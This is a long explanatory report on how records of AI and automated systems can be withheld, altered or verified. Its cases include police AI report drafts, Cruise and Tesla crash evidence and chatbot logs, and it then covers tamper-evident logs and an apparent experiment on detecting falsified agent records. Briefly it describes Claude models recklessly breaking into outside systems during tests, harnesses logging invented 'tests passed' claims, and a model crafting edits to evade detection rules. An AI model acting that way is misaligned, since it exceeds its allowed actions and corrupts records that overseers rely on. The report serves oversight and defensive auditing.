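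The Act can still provide a partial check when the developer and the operator each hold a copy, because neither can delete the other's and each may want to show that the other was at fault. This works less well when both would lose from disclosure, or when one company fills both roles. The AI Office can also take a copy that the company cannot destroy, though only of logs that still exist when it arrives. Minnesota's investigators similarly kept their hard drives after federal agencies stopped cooperating.

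The Act has separate rules for police who use AI to look for a suspect's face in recorded footage. They must document each search in the police file, which they keep themselves. They must show this documentation to the supervising authorities on request, but they can leave out sensitive operational data.

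## Have makers and users of AI systems withheld their records?

Police also use AI to write their reports. Draft One, a product of the body-camera company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a first draft. Axon designed it to discard that draft, so nobody could later tell which sentences came from the officer and which from the software. The case is unusually well documented because Axon publicly explained its choice.

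### Police reports without a first draft

When an officer stops recording, the audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later, according to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the officer can dictate or type extra details and then use Draft One to generate a narrative. The software works from the transcript and does not analyse the video images. It leaves a bracketed prompt where information is missing, such as something the officer saw but did not say aloud. The officer corrects the text, signs a statement that it matches their recollection, and submits it or pastes it into the department's records system.

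The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using police records and Axon's manuals. It found that the software saved neither its first draft nor the officer's edits, so only the finished report survived. If a report states that a suspect made a threatening gesture, the officer may have added this from memory, or the software may have guessed it from the audio. A defence lawyer could check the claim against the video, if the camera was pointing the right way, but could not find out whether the officer or the software had introduced it. An officer caught in a contradiction could blame the software, and nobody could prove otherwise.

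Axon was open with its customers about this. At a recorded roundtable, its senior product manager for generative AI said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design". He explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices, and said they need not worry about extra copies "floating around".

EFF took the first reason to mean that Axon did not want police to have to give the drafts to judges, defence lawyers or campaigners. A more charitable reading is that Axon wanted to save its customers work, since prosecutors must review documents before disclosing them to the defence. Defendants lose the same evidence whatever the motive. The second reason is better, because each extra copy of a sensitive text could leak. But the department already stores the footage the report is based on, and that footage is usually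 more intrusive than the draft.

Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a typed report. The comparison fails because software writes the first version of a Draft One report. The differences between that version and the one the officer signs are the best evidence of how carefully the officer checked the software's draft.

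Draft One's logs recorded when an officer asked for a draft, signed the statement or changed a setting, but none of the text. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not list the reports written with Draft One. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 such reports from a period of about four months, because they included a disclosure that staff could search for.

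Axon knew more about AI-written police reports than some of its customers did. In 2024 the police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-written reports after a journalist asked for them. An Axon representative first replied that there was no filter for such reports, then wrote that the company tracked them internally and exported the data. Axon also told the Frederick police about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass its safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

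A June document from Axon (2025) describes software that compared Draft One's drafts with the reports officers submitted and stored the results. Axon said it filtered out personal information and that no employee would look at the data. The comparison EFF wanted was therefore technically possible, at least for Axon.

EFF wants police to stop using AI to write reports, so it is not neutral about Draft One. But its main finding is based on Axon's own account of how the product worked.

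### What California's law changed

California's SB 524, signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft as long as they keep the official report. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 524*, also requires an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage behind the report. The report must name the software, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, which gives officers some protection because a lawyer cannot present a mistake in the software's draft as something they said.

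The state's public defenders sponsored the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Putman reported in *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* that organisations representing police chiefs and officers worried about the administrative burden, although the officers' group said amendments had improved the final version. Earlier in 2025, Utah passed a law that requires AI-written reports to carry a disclaimer and be checked by the officer. EFF noted that California went further by requiring departments to keep the draft.

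Draft One could not meet that requirement when the governor signed the bill. EFF saw three ways to comply: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using it. Fresno police, an early customer, said they already had disclosures and audit trails and needed only a minor change. Those audit trails could show who had used Draft One, but EFF's findings suggest they did not preserve the text it generated.

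Axon changed the product by adding a setting that saves the first draft before the officer edits it. The setting was originally announced for December 2025 and is described in the user guide Axon revised in May 2026. It is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. A California department that leaves it off breaks the law unless it saves the drafts in some other way.

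Departments can also set the system to delete each draft along with the footage it came from. If a department keeps a type of footage for five years and the matching reports for ten, the system would delete the drafts five years earlier than SB 524 allows. Axon warns departments with such schedules not to use automatic deletion. Without it, the system keeps drafts indefinitely, except those attached to reports that a department expunges or partly seals.

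Draft One does not store the details that an officer dictates or types before the software writes a report, although its log shows whether the officer supplied any. If a saved first draft contains a claim that is not in the transcript, the draft does not show whether the officer supplied the claim or the software invented it. SB 524 defines the first draft as text produced solely by AI, so a department could meet the law's requirement and still be unable to tell where the claim came from.

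Other changes make the software easier to audit. Administrators can now produce a report of Draft One use across all officers, which EFF found no way to do in 2025. The logs also record when someone downloads or deletes an original draft, or changes how long the system keeps it.

The department still holds the drafts, controls the settings and answers requests for copies. But a missing draft is now a breach of the law in California, and a defence lawyer can ask the department to explain why it is missing.

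### Evidence from cars and chatbots

There are still few disputes over AI agents' logs, so the other well-documented cases are analogies from cars and chatbots. A car's crash data resembles an agent's log because it records what an automated system detected and did, and the manufacturer often holds the fullest copy. But a crash leaves wreckage, injuries and witnesses, and it brings the police, while an agent that refunds the wrong hotel guest leaves much less for an outsider to find. Chatbot transcripts are more like agent logs, though they mostly record conversation rather than actions such as payments.

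### Which video did Cruise show?

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman on a crossing and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

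The taxi's cameras recorded the crash. Police could have impounded the vehicle, but they let Cruise take it back to its premises in exchange for a 14-second clip. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported this exchange after Cruise hired it to investigate how the company had dealt with officials and journalists. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities regulator.

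Cruise produced several versions of the video, and different people saw different ones.

| Video | What it showed | Who saw it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 seconds | The other car throwing the woman into the taxi's path, but not the dragging | Police, on the night |
| 21 seconds, a slowed version of the first | The same events, stopping just before the taxi hit her | Journalists |
| 45 seconds, from nine cameras | The whole crash, including the dragging | City transport, police and fire officials on 3 October; the federal road-safety regulator received a copy that day |
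| Nine minutes, from six cameras | The crash and the rescue, without the lower front views that showed the dragging best | California's vehicle regulator, on 13 October |

The video shown to journalists was genuine, and it corrected early reports that had wrongly blamed the taxi for the first collision. Employees told the firm that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had wanted to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Cruise's staff apparently did not know about the dragging when they first showed the clip, but an engineer told colleagues about it at 3:45 the next morning. Even after that, Cruise continued to give journalists an incomplete account, and it never showed them the full video. Like the New York police's first video of Miguel Richards's death, the clip ended before the part that could hurt the organisation releasing it.

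#### The dispute with California's vehicle regulator

Cruise met with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October. Three weeks later, the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped the company's driverless service. The DMV found that the video it saw at the meeting ended when the taxi first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended the service on the grounds that the vehicles were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

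Cruise's staff said they had played the full video, or tried to, over a poor internet connection. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence supported them, although a forensic review could not establish which file they had shown. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging, though more than 100 employees knew about it by then. Employees reported second-hand that a colleague who attended the meeting had said "we dodged a bullet" afterwards.

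The DMV then asked for the full recording from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the impact. Cruise uploaded nothing by the deadline and asked to present its video first. On 13 October it showed the six-camera version. Cruise employees recalled a DMV official objecting that this was not the video the department had seen before, and asking for the nine-camera view. Cruise uploaded that video the same day. If the employees remembered correctly, the objection suggests that the DMV had seen at least part of the nine-camera video on 3 October.

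The law firm found no proof that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But it did not interview the regulators, so its account of the meetings depends largely on Cruise's employees and documents. The firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that its report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors (Smith, 2024).

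#### What Cruise admitted

Cruise's later admission concerned a different regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Employees tried to show NHTSA the video on 3 October, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, though it should have described what happened after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day, but it did not correct the report, and it omitted the dragging from another report ten days after the crash.

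In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2024) describes a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms. NHTSA had already fined the company $1.5 million over incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

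The admission went further than the law firm's findings ten months earlier, because the charge included intent to influence the investigation. The admission did not settle the dispute over which video the DMV saw. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the results and giving them information they could not otherwise have obtained.

Cruise filed a false report even though NHTSA had a copy of the video, but NHTSA could check the report against that copy. With only the written account, the regulator would have had to find the omission some other way.

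Cruise accepted all the law firm's conclusions and apologised to the injured woman, regulators and the public. Vogt left, as did nine other people in December 2023, including leaders from the legal and government affairs teams. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### The crash data Tesla said it did not have

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

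The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had hidden or lost important evidence, including data and video from the seconds before the crash. The news site Electrek, which reviewed the trial evidence, reported that the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only complete one. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that a hacker working for the plaintiffs had recovered traces of the data from the car's computer, and that Tesla then found the file on its own servers.

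Tesla admitted that it had been wrong about the data but denied hiding it. According to the Associated Press, the company said it had made a mistake and honestly had not thought the data was there. A Tesla lawyer told the *Post* that the company had handled the matter clumsily but had done nothing improper. Deleting data from the car and failing to produce the server copy are separate acts, and some coverage mentions only the deletion. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), for example, refers to reports that Tesla had deleted some of the vehicle's data.

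In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict was about the car, and the main arguments on its design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to make them pay attention, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The missing data may have influenced the punitive award, but the jury did not separately decide whether Tesla had concealed anything.

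Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla said a pre-trial agreement would limit the total to $172 million even if its appeal failed, and that the plaintiffs dispute this. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji (2026). Their main arguments, neither of which depends on what Tesla did with the data, were that large awards discourage innovation and that the trial court had ignored a limit in Florida law.

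The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they had a damaged computer to examine. Someone harmed by an agent running on a company's servers would normally have no such device, and might have to accept the company's claim that no log existed.

### A request for a dead man's chats

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then himself. Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had strengthened Soelberg's delusion that his mother was part of a plot against him.

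The estate also alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the full history of Soelberg's conversations. The estate could quote some of them because he had posted videos of himself scrolling through them. The Associated Press found no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself in the public conversations. The unreleased ones could therefore strengthen or weaken the estate's case, and OpenAI was in a position to know which.

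OpenAI's first statement called the deaths heartbreaking and said the company would review the lawsuit, but did not address the complaint about the logs. The refusal is the estate's allegation, and it doesn't show that OpenAI deleted anything or disobeyed a court. There is also a plausible reason to refuse a private request. The account belonged to Soelberg, and many users would not want a company to give their conversations to someone else's estate. That reason weakens once a judge can limit who sees the transcripts and how they may use them.

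In an earlier case, over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, OpenAI instead gave the court transcripts of his conversations under seal, so the judge could read them but the public could not. His parents already had the conversations and had quoted from them in their lawsuit. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, published in November 2025, OpenAI objected that the portions they chose needed more context.

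A company can reasonably object when a plaintiff quotes only the most damaging messages. Adams's estate also objected to a partial record, but it could not supply the rest. Preserving the chats, as a judge ordered in the *New York Times* copyright case, would solve this problem only if the estate could also obtain them.

### Records that companies chose to share

Some AI companies have published damaging information about their own systems. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company judged that the models had behaved recklessly and reported no attempt at concealment.

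These incidents involved AI systems taking actions, so they are more relevant to agent logs than a car crash is. The disclosures show that companies do not always hide bad news, but readers had to rely on Anthropic to find the incidents, interpret the models' behaviour and decide how much to publish. The owners of the affected systems may have had their own logs, which could confirm a break-in, but they would not have had the instructions given to the model or its written reasoning.

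The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from a test it ran in July 2026. It therefore had its own record of what an Anthropic model had done and did not need to ask the company for one. It could also replay the scenario under different conditions, and it described these replays that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Anthropic published its own assessment of the incident.

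When two organisations with different interests each give an account, it is harder for either to leave out something important. But the record could reflect badly on the institute's precautions as well as on Anthropic's model, because the institute had run the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off.

A company can also let an outsider see its records while controlling what the public learns from them. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The study used internal data provided by Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. These were research records rather than logs of agents working for customers, but the question of control is similar.

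Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This reason is credible, since competitors would benefit from details of which methods work. But withholding them also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot judge how much of the evidence was sensitive without seeing it.

METR's access still allowed it to conclude that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. The public could learn of this disagreement but could not examine most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

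## What can a tamper-evident log prove?

An outsider who obtains a company's log still has to decide whether to trust it. An ordinary log is a text file, and anyone with permission to edit it can change a line without leaving an obvious mark. A tamper-evident log is structured so that an outsider who checks it can detect later changes. It doesn't prevent changes, and whoever holds the file can still delete it.

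This structure protects a log's integrity. It does much less for completeness, because an action that nobody recorded leaves nothing to tamper with.

### How a hash chain works

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length called a digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a digest of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest, so the digest can serve as a fingerprint.

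A hash chain links the entries of a log by including each digest in the calculation of the next:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the digest after entry i, and h_(i−1) is the digest before it. Each digest therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose, for example, that each entry in the hotel's log is a number, and the hash function multiplies the previous digest by seven, adds the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The starting digest is zero. A forger could easily defeat this toy function, but it links the entries in the same way as a real one.

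| Entry | Number recorded | Original digest | Digest if entry 2 becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount the guest asks for | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 2. Bookings found under "Ward" | 2 | 682 | 681 |
| 3. Booking the agent picks | 17 | 791 | 784 |
| 4. Time the manager approves | 916 | 453 | 404 |

After the agent refunds the wrong guest, the hotel changes entry 2 so that the search appears to have found only one booking, which makes the manager's approval look reasonable. If the hotel changes nothing else, anyone who repeats the calculation will get 681 instead of the 682 in the log, which reveals the edit.

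But the hotel can also recalculate the digests that follow. The formula is public, and a computer can do this in a fraction of a second. The altered log then contains 240, 681, 784 and 404, which is a valid chain, so checking the log on its own finds nothing wrong.

The hotel can't do this unnoticed if it has already given the last digest, 453, to someone else, such as its insurer. A digest left with an outsider is called a checkpoint. When the insurer recalculates the chain and gets 404, it knows someone has changed at least one of the first four entries. The checkpoint doesn't show which entry changed or what it used to contain. Recovering the original text requires a saved copy.

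Operators can also sign their logs digitally, using a private key to sign a digest. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. Signing alone doesn't prevent a rewrite, because the operator can sign the new version too. Signatures are more useful on checkpoints. If the hotel signed 453 before sending it to the insurer, it cannot later claim that the insurer invented the number.

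### Protecting a log from the machine that writes it

*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes how to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The method combines a hash chain with a secret key that changes after every entry. The machine uses the current key to authenticate an entry, replaces the key with its hash, and erases the old one. A trusted computer elsewhere stores the first key, so it can compute all the others.

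An intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101. Hash functions can't be reversed, so the intruder can't recover the earlier keys or forge the first 100 entries. They can delete those entries, but the trusted computer will detect the gap when it next receives the log.

An earlier version of the work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, lists several uses for this method, including on a computer whose controller may want to "rewrite history". The method is weaker against such a person than against an intruder, because an operator who controls the machine from the start could secretly keep the first key and use it to recalculate the whole log before handing it over.

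Schneier and Kelsey also acknowledged that no method can protect entries written after a takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine records. In a 2006 mailing-list message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey repeated the warning that this kind of log is no help unless the machine is recording accurately in the first place.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the party that writes and signs the log is untrustworthy from the beginning, which is closer to the hotel's situation. In their design, the logger issues a signed checkpoint after every entry. Whoever submitted the entry immediately passes the checkpoint to outside auditors, who can later ask the logger for proof that the entry is still there.

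A plain hash chain makes such proofs cumbersome, because the auditor has to go through every entry between two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach used a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs. With four entries, the calculation is:

- a = H(entry 1), b = H(entry 2), c = H(entry 3), d = H(entry 4)
- p = H(a, b) and q = H(c, d)
- root = H(p, q)

The checkpoint is the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the hotel supplies the entry, d and p. The auditor calculates c from the entry, q from c and d, and the root from p and q. If the result matches the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. The auditor doesn't have to read entries 1, 2 and 4, which may contain other guests' details.

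Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach report a proof of about 3 kilobytes, versus 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain. The same tree can also be used to prove that a new checkpoint extends an old one without changing any entries the old one covered. Public logs of website security certificates use this structure.

An operator could also keep two versions of its log and show one to a regulator and the other to a court. Each would be valid on its own, so outsiders would have to compare the checkpoints they received. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this with a prototype logger for agents by creating a second version of a log at ten different points. The hash chain and Merkle tree alone exposed none of these second versions, but comparison with checkpoints published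 on a blockchain exposed all ten.

Someone therefore has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and a company that knows nobody will look at a checkpoint can tamper with the entries that checkpoint covers.

### How much history can an operator rewrite?

A checkpoint protects only the entries that came before it. If the hotel had left its last checkpoint with the insurer after entry 1, the insurer would hold the number 240, which matches both the original and the altered log. The hotel could then change entries 2 to 4 without the checkpoint revealing it.

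The interval between checkpoints therefore limits how much recent history an operator can rewrite. Suppose the manager approves the mistaken refund at 09:16 and the guest complains at 09:20. If checkpoints happen at midnight, the hotel has more than 14 hours after the complaint to alter the log before committing to a version, compared with 40 minutes if they happen every hour on the hour.

Some systems make a checkpoint after a set number of entries instead of a set number of hours. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated how much of the log this leaves open to rewriting when an agent records one event a second. A checkpoint every 10 events leaves 10 seconds open, and one every 1,000 events leaves about 17 minutes. But a hotel agent might record only 200 events a day, so a checkpoint every 1,000 events would leave up to five days open. Agents that record few events therefore need checkpoints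 at fixed times as well.

Schneier and Kelsey described the interval as a "knob" that the system's designer can turn. If the designer expects attackers to take over the machine every minute, the machine should send its entries at least that often. If takeovers are rare, less frequent contact may be enough. With a fast and reliable connection, the machine can send each entry immediately, and the problem of rewriting mostly disappears.

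This reasoning works less well when the operator is the adversary, because an operator doesn't need to break in and can choose when to tamper. It can also delay a checkpoint after an incident and blame a network fault. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that an outsider monitor whether checkpoints arrive regularly. A late checkpoint does not prove tampering, but the outsider can ask for an explanation while the incident is recent.

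### The fourth email

None of these methods helps if an entry was never in the log. Zhao illustrates this with the hypothetical firm whose agent emails outsiders. The firm's permission server should hold a person's approval for each external email with an attachment. The agent's log is hash-chained and signed, and it passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which handles all the firm's external email, shows four from the agent's account.

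The chain could be valid because the firm removed an entry and recalculated the digests, which an outside checkpoint might have exposed. Or nobody ever wrote a fourth entry, and a checkpoint would not help because it would be a correct digest of an incomplete log.

The gateway's record shows that the fourth email existed, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the logging software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The permission server has no approval for the email, but if a person sent it, the policy on agents does not apply. Zhao therefore classifies this email as undecidable and recommends that the gateway record which program sends each message.

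A missing approval can be equally ambiguous. In another part of the case, the permission server lost an hour of its log during a storage migration, and the agent sent one of its emails during that hour. No surviving record contains an approval, but one may have existed. Treating the email as a violation would be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a failure. The NYPD's missing video files are ambiguous in the same way, because some of those dispatches may have involved nothing that officers had to record.

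#### Why a company's own log cannot prove that every action complied

Zhao also offers a short proof that applies beyond this case. Imagine two possible histories of the same month:

- In one, the agent sends emails A and B, both with approval.
- In the other, it sends A and B with approval and C without, and leaves C out of its log.

The agent's log is identical in both histories, so someone who reads only that log has to reach the same conclusion in both. "Every email complied" is false in the second history, and "some email did not comply" is false in the first. The reader can therefore safely conclude only that the log does not show whether every email complied.

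Signing the log, chaining its entries or leaving checkpoints doesn't change this, because the signed entries and their digests are also identical in the two histories. To support the claim that every email complied, an auditor needs a record that the audited party didn't write and that would have shown email C if it had existed.

Proving a violation takes much less evidence. One email that the agent definitely sent, and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it, are enough to contradict the claim that every email was approved, even if other records are missing. A company's own log can therefore more easily help incriminate the company than clear it. Similarly, a single police video can show misconduct, but ruling it out takes more than a set of videos the force selected.

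Zhao's proof assumes that independent records are accurate and that the audited company may omit actions from its log but never invents them. If the company could also invent actions, its log would be even weaker evidence that it had complied.

The proof sets a high standard by requiring a conclusion that can never be wrong. Financial auditors accept less than certainty when they check samples and ignore errors too small to matter, but Zhao doesn't consider either practice. If surprise checks had repeatedly found a hotel's log complete, it would be reasonable to have some confidence in next month's log. That confidence should fall after a serious incident, when the hotel has the most reason to leave something out.

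Auditors also have an established way to look for omissions. They start from an outsider's document, such as a bank's confirmation, and check whether the company's books contain the matching transaction. To look for invented entries, they start from the books and check for a matching document. An agent's actions often leave no such outside document, because the harness may be the only software that records them.

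#### What different second writers can see

Zhao proposes that standards require each company to name a second writer for every type of action with serious consequences and to compare the two records regularly. The bystanders who filmed Alex Pretti's death were second writers by chance. Some companies' agents already use services that could serve as second writers.

The hotel's payment company records each refund, and its email provider records each message to a guest. Neither would have a record of the £2,400 refund that the agent requested and the harness rejected, because that request never left the hotel's software. The model's developer might have a copy, since the request began as the model's output. Each second writer records only the events that pass through it, so the right choice depends on which claim someone wants to check.

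Second writers also create another copy of sensitive information. Zhao suggests they keep only the details needed to settle the claim, with limits on access and storage time. For a refund, the amount, recipient and time might be enough, without the guest's whole email.

### Testing seals, readers and an outside record

Dai and colleagues tested three ways to check an agent's record: a cryptographic seal that the harness applies itself, careful reading, and comparison with a record written outside the harness.

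None of the sixteen agent frameworks in an initial source-code review kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing intended for this purpose. The other three kept a log that the software only added to, and one of those also calculated a checksum, a simple fingerprint, of its log.

A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard, and its ratings matched the first model's in fifteen of sixteen cases. People checked other parts of the audit, but not this one. The audit covered only software with public source code, so the result does not apply to closed products such as Claude Code.

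#### A valid chain on 28 false records

The team then added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and modified the software to record falsehoods. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs, and in another 14 it added a claim the model had never made, that every test had passed.

The hash chain verified on all 28 records because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. The records were already false when the harness wrote them, so even a checkpoint after every entry would have matched.

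#### Careful readers missed many changes

Dai and colleagues tested whether an investigator could spot a false record by reading it. They copied 115 records from coding runs and, in each copy, removed, added or altered one message, for example by changing a failed test to a pass. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged whether each record was genuine, seeing the original and the altered version separately.

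| Reader | Altered records judged altered | Genuine records judged altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from genuine ones, but it missed about half of the changes. Gemini caught more changes but also wrongly flagged two in five genuine records, so its flags would be of little use to an investigator.

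These rates apply to careful tampering. The researchers revised their alterations until a strong model could compare the original with the altered copy and do no better than chance at picking the altered one. Clumsier changes would presumably be easier to spot.

Omissions were especially hard to detect. Asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also for 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek couldn't tell the two groups apart either. Both did better on the invented statement about the tests. When asked directly, Claude flagged all 14 records and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when asked only what had happened during the run, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

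Genuine records were still very useful. The three models correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the record, and in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But all three overestimated how much independent support they had, often treating the agent's own statements as if something else had confirmed them. An investigator can therefore reach the right answer from a log and still be wrong about how well the evidence supports it.

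#### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

For the third method, the researchers kept a ledger outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. Software then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or a change.

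The strictest test used 84 new runs with a model from a third company. The researchers fixed all the comparison rules before the runs began, so they could not adjust the rules to fit the results. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 changed messages and 29 of 30 omissions.

The check for inventions and changes raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of them, which were SWE-agent records with missing tool calls.

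Harnesses legitimately write some text that never passes between them and the model, such as the output of the last command, so the comparison needs exceptions for it. In an earlier test on 115 altered records, the method found 109 of the alterations. But with only the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. After they added more exceptions, it flagged one genuine record. The later test matters more because the researchers had settled the full list of exceptions before running it.

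The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to add inventions that would escape detection, in two rounds of 50 attempts. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text. They missed all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because they checked only whether the sentence had occurred at all. After the first round, the researchers made a small correction so that each genuine sentence counted only once. The corrected rules caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

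#### When the harness lies to the model too

A record of messages can also be accurate but misleading. In another 14 runs, the researchers modified a harness so that it changed failed test results to passes before sending them to the model. The ledger's copy of the messages contained the same falsehood as the harness's record, and an AI reader that had both records was fooled.

When a program finishes, it returns a code that shows whether it succeeded, and the other half of the ledger had recorded the real code. This exposed the lie in all 11 runs with a failed test to hide, and there were no false alarms in 14 comparison runs.

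A copy of the conversation between harness and model would therefore not be enough for the hotel. If the harness wrongly reported to the model that a refund had succeeded, both copies would contain the error, but the payment company's record would show what happened to the money.

#### How far the results carry

The experiment covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting no more than seven minutes. Coding suits this method because the work happens on a computer the researchers control, so they could route all communication with the model through their ledger and block every other way out. An office agent that works through a dozen outside services would be harder to enclose, and some of its actions would happen on systems where nobody could install a ledger.

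The ledger also does not check the instructions that the harness writes to the model. If the harness changes the output of the final command, which never goes back to the model, the ledger can compare it only with the program's success or failure code. One of the two alterations the ledger missed in the strictest test was of this kind.

A more serious limit is that Dai and colleagues assumed the ledger's operator was honest. In practice, one company might run both the harness and the ledger, and could alter them together. The ledger would then protect against faulty software but not against the company. The model provider's stored copies are a partial remedy. They matched the ledger, and using them in its place gave the same findings on all 84 runs, so a provider outside the operator's control could replace the ledger for the traffic it stores. Its copies would not show which programs ran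 or which files changed, and a provider that also built the agent would be one of the monitored parties.

### Four grades of evidence

Investigators can describe these differences with Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, which ranks evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it undetected.

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, the operator or the developer |
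| 1 | A log that the developer controls | The operator or the developer, but not the agent |
| 2 | A signed log with checkpoints that an outsider has witnessed | The developer, by inventing entries before the checkpoint |
| 3 | Records produced by software whose identity the hardware has confirmed | Someone who has compromised that hardware |

Each grade adds protection against another party. A transcript that the agent could edit, like the ones Claude Code saves by default, probably doesn't reach grade 1. Aider's 28 false records could have reached grade 2 if an outsider had witnessed their checkpoints, because the falsification happened before any checkpoint existed.

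A conclusion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. If an investigator relies on ten witnessed logs and one that the developer could have rewritten, the grade is 1. The investigator's standing doesn't change this. Even a regulator's auditor can't tell from the developer's logs alone whether the developer rewrote them.

#### How hardware can vouch for software

Grade 3 mainly relies on attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the computer's owner cannot easily read or change. The processor calculates a digest of the program and signs it with the hardware's own key. An outsider compares this digest with the one published for the approved version. If they match, the outsider knows which program ran, even though the operator owns the machine.

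The program also gets its own key for signing log entries, and the processor ties that key to the same digest. A valid signature then shows that the approved program wrote the entry. If the digest covered all the code that loaded, this could have exposed the modified version of aider, because its digest would have differed from the published one.

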